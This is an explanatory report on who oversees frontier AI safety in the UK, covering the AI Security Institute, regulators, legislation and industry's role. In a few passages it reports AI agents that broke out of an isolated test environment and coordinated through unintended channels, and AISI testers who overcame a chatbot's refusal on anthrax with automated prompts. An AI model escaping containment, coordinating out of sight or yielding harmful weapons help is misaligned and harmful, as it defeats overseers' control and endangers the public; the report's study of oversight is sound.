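# Government or industry: who should lead the safety oversight of frontier AI in the UK

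## Who oversees frontier AI in Britain, and how did the roles come to be divided this way?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and most have their headquarters in the United States or China. The British body that works most closely on these models is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside central government with more than a hundred technical staff. AISI tests leading models before release, but it is not a regulator. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and no British official can stop a release based on its findings. Britain also has sector regulators with legal powers in their own fields, such as Ofcom for online safety, the Information Commissioner for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. They mostly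 use those powers once a product is on the market.

That arrangement suits AI with a single use. If a bank uses software to score loan applicants, the financial regulator knows whom to ask about it. But the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that a frontier model can serve many purposes, and before release it has no customers and belongs to no sector. Whoever oversees it at that stage has to oversee the model itself, and Parliament has never given anyone a general power to do so.

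### The seven tasks

Oversight of a frontier model involves seven tasks, which different people can do. Someone has to set the acceptable risk, such as how much practical help with a biological weapon a model may give before it needs stronger safeguards or should stay unreleased. An overseer then needs access to the model, early enough to matter. Testers run experiments to find out what the model can do and how it behaves. Verifying claims is a separate task, because outsiders cannot check a developer's statements about its safeguards, security and test results just by using the model. Someone then decides whether to release the model, someone enforces that decision and any other rules, and someone responds to incidents.

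People often confuse testing with verification. In July 2026 Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, and offered MPs the details. In the transcript, part of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the two men seem to be addressing different questions. Both could be right, because AISI can test a model at length and still not know whether the version it tested is the one the public will get.

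The table below shows the division of labour in early December 2026. In it, a "safety framework" is a developer's own published set of rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. "Third-party assessors" are private or non-profit organisations, separate from the developer, that test models or audit safety claims.

| Task | Developers | AISI | Others | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
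| Setting acceptable risk | Write thresholds into their safety frameworks | Advises ministers | Ministers and Parliament could set limits but have not | Each developer |
| Access | Grant it by agreement and may withdraw it | Negotiates for it | Third-party assessors also need the developer's consent | Each developer |
| Testing | Test their own models | Tests leading models before and after release | Third-party assessors test some models | Nobody: no British rule says which tests a model must pass |
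| Verifying claims | Supply the evidence | Checks some safeguards | Third-party assessors check some claims | Nobody: the law requires no independent check |
| Deciding on release | Decide | Suggests changes beforehand | Ministers can ask for changes or delay | Each developer |
| Enforcing | Apply their own frameworks | Has no powers | Sector regulators and courts apply existing law, mostly after release; ministers hold an unused power to make AI regulations | Regulators and courts for existing law; nobody for frontier safety as such |
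| Responding to incidents | Contain and disclose their own incidents | Investigates and advises | The National Cyber Security Centre advises on defence; ministers are funding a response team | The developer for its own systems; ministers for public defences |

Developers appear in the last column more often than anyone else. When Maynard put it to the minister that Britain could not stop developers from releasing models, Narayan conceded, "We cannot stop those models". He added that Britain could not stop very capable Chinese models either, and that it should prepare to withstand the risks because it could not contain them all.

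In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported ten gaps in the British framework, most of which concern the seven tasks. Britain has no definition of acceptable harm, no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt deployment. The committee is most positive about testing and calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but it worries that the work depends on voluntary cooperation and on keeping talented staff.

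One of the ten gaps concerns what developers do with a model before anyone outside can use it, and events in 2026 suggest that oversight focused on release would miss a good deal. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described incidents over the summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond what their operators intended. One agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents set up unintended channels to coordinate over several days. All the incidents arose in testing or development environments, so a power to block release would have come too late to prevent them.

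The same statement gives the fullest official account of who responds when something goes wrong. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, had published advice in August on deploying agents safely. Ministers had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government team for incidents involving agents. AISI supplies evidence and expertise. It was also one of the organisations that had an incident, and it responded as a developer does, by stopping the activity, investigating itself and publishing the results.

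Sector regulators are responsible for enforcement. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which of them could block an AI system from deployment because of risks found early in its development. According to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), his one example was the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decision-making. He said that in most other areas regulators assess compliance after release, which he thought was a reasonable starting position because AISI studies the models beforehand.

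AISI gets involved early but has no power to compel anyone, and the regulators that have this power mostly act late. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called AISI's technical capacity world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It wanted a dedicated regulator to close the gap between AISI and the regulators.

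### Two meanings of "lead"

Whether government or industry should lead is therefore two questions. One is who should do the technical work of building tests, running them and interpreting the results. The other is who should have final authority to decide how much risk is tolerable and to enforce that decision. Developers employ most of the experts, which is a reason for them to do much of the technical work, but letting them also decide how much risk everyone else bears needs a separate argument.

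The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that decisions about risks and safeguards, informed by research and academic institutions, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Developers could still run most of the tests under this arrangement.

Britain has so far put its effort into the technical side, and Narayan's evidence in July contains the best case for doing so. He said he knew of no country outside the United States where a statute had secured early access to models. Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had got this by building a public body that the companies found worth working with. This case for keeping a mechanism that works is hard to dismiss where access is concerned, but it barely addresses what happens when AISI and a developer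 disagree about the same results. Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous" and did not rule out putting it on a statutory footing one day.

In a later speech at Imperial College London in October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, with just four inspectors at first for thousands of mills. Narayan fairly concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the mill inspectors had an Act to enforce, whereas AISI has none, though it has far more than four experts.

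### From the white paper to Bletchley

This division goes back to March 2023, when the white paper of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI to the existing regulators, with no dedicated AI regulator and, for the time being, no AI law. Labour ministers have kept the underlying idea. In *Artificial intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer from April 2026, Narayan (2026) said that nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

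Almost immediately, the same government went beyond the white paper's subject by running a Foundation Model Taskforce from April 2023. The taskforce soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the OECD's catalogue entry *AI Security Institute* (2026) treats it as AISI's direct predecessor. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, later told a committee that the emphasis had shifted towards safety after the white paper. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he allowed that the paper's tone, "if not the substance", had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety.

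On 26 October 2023, a week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak gave a speech on AI risk. He said that the only people testing the safety of the technology were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. He announced a new AI Safety Institute to take on some of the testing, but said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

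The institute opened on 2 November, the summit's second day. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented it as a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that ministers gave the institute the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities.

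AISI's founding document is a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, presented to Parliament. AISI's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In a letter to a Lords committee the same day, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety for the public interest. No Act of Parliament created AISI or defines its duties, so a prime minister can rename, move or close it without a vote, and it has since been renamed and moved.

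The institute's access to models was voluntary from the start. At Bletchley, developers agreed to let it test their models before deployment. Within months, Politico reported that some had not done so, and in 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised this as a concern, according to Computer Weekly. Its chair, Greg Clark, still thought it right to work through existing regulators, but he wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if their powers proved too weak.

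### Labour's promise and the law that never came

Labour, which formed the next government, had promised more than readiness. Its 2024 manifesto offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This narrow pledge addressed what Sunak had left out. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), sets the pledge beside what followed.

The wording was already softer by the King's Speech that July. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, which Edwards and Bond wrote for their law firm's clients, quotes the passage saying that Keir Starmer's government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, said in a news report carried by ThePrint that AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief" that ministers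 were not rushing ahead.

Ministers did start on a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* summarises media reports that DSIT wanted it to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal obligations and make AISI an arm's-length body, which normally means one with some independence from ministers. Legal obligations would have moved authority from developers to the state, while arm's-length status would have protected AISI's judgement from political pressure without necessarily giving it any power over developers.

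The Guardian reported in September 2026 that the testing law explored under Starmer had lapsed. Rough's briefing from the following month confirms only that the government had introduced no legislation to carry out the manifesto pledge. Starmer's ministers had also seemed to stop seeing a need for legislation. In February 2026, when asked whether AISI would get a statutory footing, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had "seen no reason" to reform its institutional design, though he would keep the question under review.

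In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Labour's Science Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber attacks or commit fraud. The institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Narayan, who was not the minister at the time, has since attributed the change to the growing importance of AI to national security, and thought it had probably helped with recruitment too. According to the OECD's entry, the new name broadened the mandate. This is at best half right, because Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, but also assigned bias and discrimination to other parts of his department.

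After its change of name, AISI's work still covered risks from the models themselves as well as attacks by people. Kyle's statement mentioned both, and in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's listed research topics included whether AI systems behave as intended and whether humans can keep control of them when they do not. Its legal position had not changed since 2023, but by April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and Narayan told Parliament that its findings had led developers to make changes before deployment.

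The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers asked for this power to close a possible gap in the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites. It might not cover a chatbot that neither connects users nor searches the live web. Rough describes the resulting powers as relating particularly to harms from illegal AI-generated content, and notes that ministers had not used them by October 2026. The powers are chiefly for policing what chatbots produce, and neither account mentions a right to examine a frontier model before release.

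The chatbot gap came to light because ministers were looking at online safety, but nobody had reviewed AI regulation as a whole. A Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of where existing regulation failed to cover AI. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in February 2026 whether it existed, he said he had not seen a single review of that kind. He could speak for his own department's areas, and he offered to find out about regulators outside it and write to her.

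### The end of DSIT, and where AISI sits now

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, argues that technology is not a separate sector of the economy, so DSIT's functions belong in the departments where they can have most effect. Responsibility for AI strategy, public sector use of AI and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office.

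Official web pages have since listed AISI under different departments. On 30 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on a web page whose footer still placed AISI in the department that Burnham had abolished four months earlier. AISI's profile on GOV.UK, the government's main website, places it in the Cabinet Office.

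AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the footer that suggests otherwise is almost certainly a leftover. A letter from three Secretaries of State, listed under 8 September in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), settled how DSIT's work would be divided. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the letter gave AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This new unit combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, so the letter is compatible with the GOV.UK profile. Later practice is also consistent with the move. The Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair on 23 September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the AI minister now writes to MPs from the Cabinet Office's address.

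AISI has thus moved closer to the Prime Minister and further from the regulators. The business department took AI growth and investment. The culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, took cyber security policy and responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office. It also now oversees Ofcom alone, a role it had shared with DSIT. In February, when online safety was in his portfolio, Narayan told MPs that he and AISI both often spoke to Ofcom. He now attends Cabinet and divides his time between the Prime Minister's office and the business department, while a colleague is responsible for online safety. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, questioned how much of AI policy the AI minister would oversee from day to day, and feared that Burnham had spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp. The gap that the Ada Lovelace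 Institute described about a week before the reorganisation is now a gap between departments.

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In August, Narayan said Britain would consider regulating if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, as Sandle reported for Reuters. By the autumn there was open dispute over a new law. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he declared that elected governments must shape the future of AI. He "asked" developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to decline.

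## How far behind developers is the government in people, money and information?

Burnham's offer to help developers with independent evaluation assumes that AISI can keep up with them. That depends on the capacity gap, which is how far a public body falls short of developers in expert staff, pay, computing power, inside information and speed. AISI comes closest to developers in the skill of its staff and is furthest behind in inside information. This is a problem for ministers because extra money helps greatly with staffing but gives AISI almost no additional access to inside information.

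### Staff

AISI had about 100 technical staff in the year to March, according to DSIT's annual accounts (DSIT, 2026). That is roughly half of its workforce, which an undated Civil Service job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts at about 200. The rest work on policy, operations and national security. AISI says that no other government has a larger technical team working on AI safety.

Finding a flaw in a model takes far fewer people than training one, though a hundred specialists could not build what OpenAI or Google DeepMind builds. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes an AISI team that needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When an unnamed chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, four AISI experts used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until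 it answered. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

That is good evidence that AISI is skilled at attacking safeguards, where testers need to find only one way past them. It is weaker evidence that AISI could check everything a developer claims about a model, because testers would then have to look for problems they have no reason to expect and judge when they have looked hard enough.

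Keeping good people may be harder than finding them. Some call a spell at the AI Security Institute (AISI) a "tour of duty", which implies that staff will leave, and its *Careers* page includes endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, regard the technical staff as AISI's most critical asset and warn against giving them other jobs as well, such as funding research or promoting AI in public services. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise. That expertise needs refreshing because a former OpenAI researcher's knowledge of the company starts to go out of date once she leaves.

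### Pay and hiring

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. A package of $2 million, the least that "multimillion" can mean, would be worth about ten times AISI's maximum if it covered one year, or about two and a half times that maximum per year if it were spread over four years, as share awards often are.

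AISI's pension narrows the difference a little. The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary, which excludes the "technical talent allowance" that makes up the rest of technical pay. Even if the whole £145,000 counted, the contribution would add about £42,000 and reduce the ratio from ten to one to eight to one.

Shares are a bigger problem than salaries, because the Treasury can raise salaries but has no shares to offer. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, about 225 times as much.

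AISI already pays well by Whitehall's standards. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Dunton, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Cabinet Office was offering up to £163,000 for a director to promote AI across departments. The maximum salary for this senior post, which reports to a director-general, was only £18,000 more than AISI can pay people below its leadership. Matching developers' pay would mean paying researchers several times what their own directors earn, which would be hard to defend to the rest of the civil service.

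Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. Among the attractions of the work, AISI can offer access to models from several developers before release and freedom from commercial pressure.

AISI also needed a way round the ordinary hiring rules, so in 2024 it approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to government jobs. The civil service normally has to hold a fair and open competition, but the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the people AISI wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week.

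The law allows exceptions, and the Commission piloted a new kind with AISI, called "Class Approvals". The Commission approves a type of role and how AISI must assess candidates for it, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI can then hire a small number of people on those terms and report on them afterwards. The pilot went well enough that the Commission raised the department's allowance of exceptions and offered the method to other organisations.

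The drawback is that such jobs can be temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's Head of Testing as a 24-month temporary appointment, notified in April 2025, so the term would end around April 2027. AISI's Head of Alignment, whose field is whether AI systems do what people intend, was also appointed by exception that month.

Security vetting can also delay access to information for staff who come from abroad. AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, and some roles need no vetting. For roles that need it, the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Someone who moves from San Francisco may therefore test models long before they can see the intelligence about who might misuse them.

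### Money and computing power

The Star puts government funding for AISI at £360 million. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. The two sums total £480 million, though neither source gives the period its figure covers. This is a lot by the standards of governments, as AISI's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Ministers also talk of £500 million from the Budget, but according to the Prime Minister's Office that sum covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier models.

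The amount of specialist work AISI can buy with the extra £120 million depends on whose pay scale it uses. At £145,000 a year each, the money would cover about 830 years of work before pensions and other costs, enough to double the technical staff for eight years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the sum to $161 million. At $2 million a year each, that would cover 80 years, and another hundred specialists would use it up in under ten months. Money can close much of the gap in staff numbers if enough good people accept public pay.

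Computing power is harder to compare. AISI promises recruits "ample compute", which is too vague to measure. The Treasury's announcement contains a better clue. OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new public AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits, which pay for the use of their models. The full amount would be twice the £100 million of public money going into the lab, and two-thirds more than the increase in AISI's funding. The companies presumably value the credits at their own prices, so the gift will cost them less than £200 million.

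A shortage of computing power can also make test results wrong. In July AISI warned that anyone reading an estimate of a model's cyber risk should consider how much computing power went into it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent with more time and attempts will often get further into a task. If the tester stops paying after an hour, the result shows only what the model can do in an hour, and an attacker with a bigger budget may get much more out of it. Low-budget tests therefore tend to make models look safer than they are. More money would help here, probably more reliably than it does with pay, because anyone can buy computing power at the market price.

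### Inside information

The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train and create the leading models. The researchers can learn a lot by experimenting on the models they get before release, but tests of a nearly finished model reveal little about what went into it, how earlier versions behaved or what worries the developer's staff.

The events of late November show how much the government relies on developers for this kind of knowledge. On 28 November Burnham pressed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Two days later AISI warned him in a public letter that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, lists its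 main figures. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the figures on how much of their research AI now does. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal data to estimate how much faster models are improving.

None of this makes the figures wrong, and the companies had no obvious reason to alarm a prime minister. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot see for itself how much work OpenAI's agents do from day to day. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, covers what evidence would help governments and the public track the trend. AISI probably lacks that evidence, since it would otherwise have little need to raise the subject.

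Hiring former employees of developers helps, since they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive. But they can't supply a developer's latest training results. The government gets those, and access to the models themselves, only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI got its access back after 17 days. A much larger budget would not have shortened the wait.

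### Speed

In May 2026 AISI reported how long a cyber task could be before frontier models stopped completing it reliably. Since late 2024 that limit had been doubling every five months, and the newest models were well above the trend. Narayan later gave Parliament this finding. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. One of its tests, for example, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

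AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for some cyber tasks at roughly eight months, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. So AISI raised its estimate of the pace within months of first publishing one.

Public bodies move more slowly than developers. Computer Weekly reported that when Burnham abolished DSIT, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. Legislation is slow too. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and at the end of November 2026 they were still promising to pass it and planning another amendment. The table shows how much longer the tasks AI can do would become during such delays if either trend held steady.

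| Delay | Length | Growth if tasks double every eight months | Growth if they double every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring at the speed AI specialists expect | 1 week | 2% | 3% |
| Reorganising a department, or a bill's first year in Parliament | 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| Usual minimum residence for the lower levels of vetting | 24 months | 8 times | 28 times |

These figures cover one field, and a model that can complete tasks five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. Trends can also change. But a law that names particular abilities or tests could easily be out of date when it comes into force, and a job description could become outdated in the same way.

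AISI can move quickly. In April it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. The delays come mostly from the government processes around AISI. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, told the New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to institutions such as governments kept her up at night. More money reduces some of the delay, because a well-funded body can employ specialists before it needs them, but it does not give Parliament more time to legislate.

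### Do AI tools narrow the gap?

If AI can do research, it can also do some of the work of evaluators, and a small public body should gain a lot from that. AISI's anthrax test already relied on a program to write and send thousands of prompts. AISI has built Inspect, free software for testing models, which evaluators in other countries use. Because automated tests can run day and night, a team of a hundred can do more than its size suggests, and AISI can choose among several developers' models for this work.

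Developers have the same tools, however, and get the best ones first. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI calculates that for every day each of its researchers works, the AI agents they direct now do nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. AI models lead 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, or roughly 300 for every member of AISI's technical staff.

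OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. They need help with the rest or fail, so it would be a mistake to count them as 30,000 colleagues. But METR estimates that models are now improving about twice as fast as before, and AISI has to match that pace.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in a letter to Burnham that it believed capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained "highly uncertain" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI also thinks that faster research could move faster than the work of measuring abilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards, but it sees reasons why progress might slow down.

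For now the tools probably widen the gap. They will let AISI test more than it otherwise could, but a developer can use its newest model as soon as it runs, in some cases months before release, while AISI has to wait for access. AISI must also check that an AI tester is reliable before trusting its results, which takes up some of the time saved. More money would let AISI run more agents, but it would need a different kind of agreement from the ones it has to get the best models as early as the developer's own staff do.

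### The sector regulators

Sector regulators need different information and skills from AISI. Ofcom, for example, can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue under the Online Safety Act, and it does not usually need to know how a developer trained a frontier model. A financial regulator can judge a bank's lending software by examining the bank's decisions, but it needs staff who understand both lending and AI. For much of their work, then, regulators should be compared with the firms they regulate, which have far more modest AI teams than OpenAI.

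When many firms build their products on the same few frontier models, a weakness in one model can turn up in a bank, a search service and a water company at once. Each regulator then has to understand a system that none of the firms it regulates made. AISI may already have tested that model, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

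Regulators compete for many of the same specialists and cannot offer them unreleased models to work on. They also differ in how freely they can set pay. The Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees on financial firms, and its staff are not civil servants. Ofwat, the water regulator, is part of the civil service and must follow its hiring rules. In January 2026 it used an exception to open competition to appoint a Director of Data for 24 months, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026). AISI has used the same kind of temporary exception, although one appointment at Ofwat proves little about regulators in general.

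Digital skills have been in short supply across government for years. DSIT listed a failure to build them among its principal risks for 2025 to 2026, as it had the year before. In May 2026 the department's most senior official wrote to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, Mian (2026) put back the dates for five of the committee's recommendations on the use of AI in government, citing limited resources and restructuring. The five included a framework for buying AI and getting people with digital expertise into leadership. Two months later Burnham abolished DSIT, which had set the new dates.

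The government wants one in ten civil servants to work in a digital, data or technology role by 2030. The share rose from 3.6% in March 2021 to 5.2% in March 2025. At that rate, 0.4 percentage points a year, it would reach 10% in 2037. These roles include everything from web design to database management, so specialists in frontier AI hold only a tiny share of them.

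## Does a shortage of public experts mean that industry should lead?

Some people conclude from the capacity gap that developers should run safety oversight themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. Good oversight of frontier AI needs deep technical expertise.
2. Developers have that expertise, and government does not.
3. Government cannot catch up, because it pays less and moves more slowly.
4. Developers should therefore lead.

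A weaker form of the argument concludes from the same shortage only that regulators cannot oversee the safety of frontier AI without working partnerships with developers. People often confuse this with the conclusion that industry should lead, which needs far more support.

### Who holds which view

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in a television interview in May 2023 that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that nobody in government could get it right, according to the technology site Futurism. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported his fear that early government rules are "always written in a restrictive way". Schmidt preferred that the main companies first agree to avoid a race to the bottom. Government could later put a regulatory structure around whatever industry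 had roughly got right. He had some experience of government, having chaired a US national commission on AI and security.

Schmidt has also identified the main weakness in his own proposal. MIT Sloan reports that he suggested a group of 10 to 20 people draw up a list of possible rules, then asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on anything. By October 2023, the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) reported, apparently paraphrasing him, that governments would need to lead the way with regulation. The May interview may therefore be a poor guide to his settled view, but it is still the clearest statement of the argument.

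Developers have asked Parliament for less than a leading role. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, told the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee in November 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. He also said that companies and government need to collaborate, and called it "incredibly valuable" to have an outside body such as AISI assess the risk of models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that regulation was necessary, but that policymakers should first verify that there was a gap in the law. A month later, in a session with Meta and Microsoft, the same committee heard that companies would welcome more consistent standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI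 regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Google DeepMind has also agreed to deepen its work with AISI, in the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*.

AI companies have an interest in what kind of regulator they work with. Both Google witnesses praised Britain's approach of regulating AI according to its use. Walden gave the example of tax advice, where professional bodies can decide how advisers should use AI. That works for tax advisers but not for a frontier model before release, because the model belongs to no sector. Someone could agree with Google that regulators need partners but disagree with it about which regulators Britain should have.

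### Which expertise, and who can acquire it

Building a model and judging whether it is safe enough take different kinds of knowledge. Ghahramani made a similar point when he warned the Lords not to expect too much from transparency. Someone who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would still not know its effect on the person using it. To estimate that effect, an overseer needs specialists in subjects such as pathogens, fraud or power grids, as well as people who can train a model. Developers are not the only organisations that employ such specialists.

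Developers' knowledge of their own models has limits too. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, told the same committee that models had done things that some of the field's best researchers had thought impossible. He said nobody was completely sure of having everything under control. The agents that went beyond their operators' intentions in the summer of 2026 support his point. Developers still know more about their models than anyone else does, but less than Schmidt's remark implies.

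He also confuses where people work with what they know when he says "non-industry person". A researcher who moves from OpenAI to AISI keeps their expertise. The remark was closer to the truth in May 2023, when the government's taskforce was a few weeks old. Since then, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, and ten other countries have set up similar organisations. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) describes Westminster as attracting leading AI thinkers. These are favourable accounts of one organisation with unusual freedom over hiring, and they provide little evidence about the rest of government. But they are enough to show that "cannot catch up" is too strong, at least for skills, because governments can hire experts if they change the rules that keep them away.

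Others accept Schmidt's premise but conclude instead that the state should become more capable. Qureshi, a critic of the current government model, says in Think Digital Partners' *UK government must confront hard truths* (2026) that "you cannot regulate what you do not understand." He blames constrained pay, heavy reliance on contractors and structural inefficiency, all of which ministers could address. The Royal Statistical Society (2023) recommended building data science skills among regulators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that nobody can manage AI safety unless government assembles the right skills.

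The argument that industry should lead because it has inside information is partly circular. AISI knows little about how developers train their models partly because no law obliges them to tell it, and the argument would make that ignorance a reason to deny AISI legal powers. Defenders of voluntary partnership can fairly reply that a legal demand produces documents, whereas a developer's researcher who trusts AISI may mention a worry that nobody has written down. A right to documents would not end those conversations, though it might make them more guarded.

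### Advice and authority

Even if developers had all the expertise and government could never catch up, this would justify letting developers lead only if the people who know most should also decide. British institutions mostly work on a different principle. Judges, for example, hear expert witnesses and then reach their own decision. In the civil courts of England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying them, whereas a developer's safety team has no comparable duty to the public.

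Ministers can also reject expert advice. In 2009 the government moved cannabis into a more serious legal category against the recommendation of its own advisory council on drugs. Many scientists thought this was a mistake, and it shows that politicians may disregard evidence. But the public knew who had made the decision and could vote them out.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable also involves values. A virologist can estimate how much time a model would save someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, but her expertise can't settle how much of that risk the public should accept in return for faster drug discovery. Developers, who profit from releasing models, may answer that question differently from the people who bear the risk. Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* addresses the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

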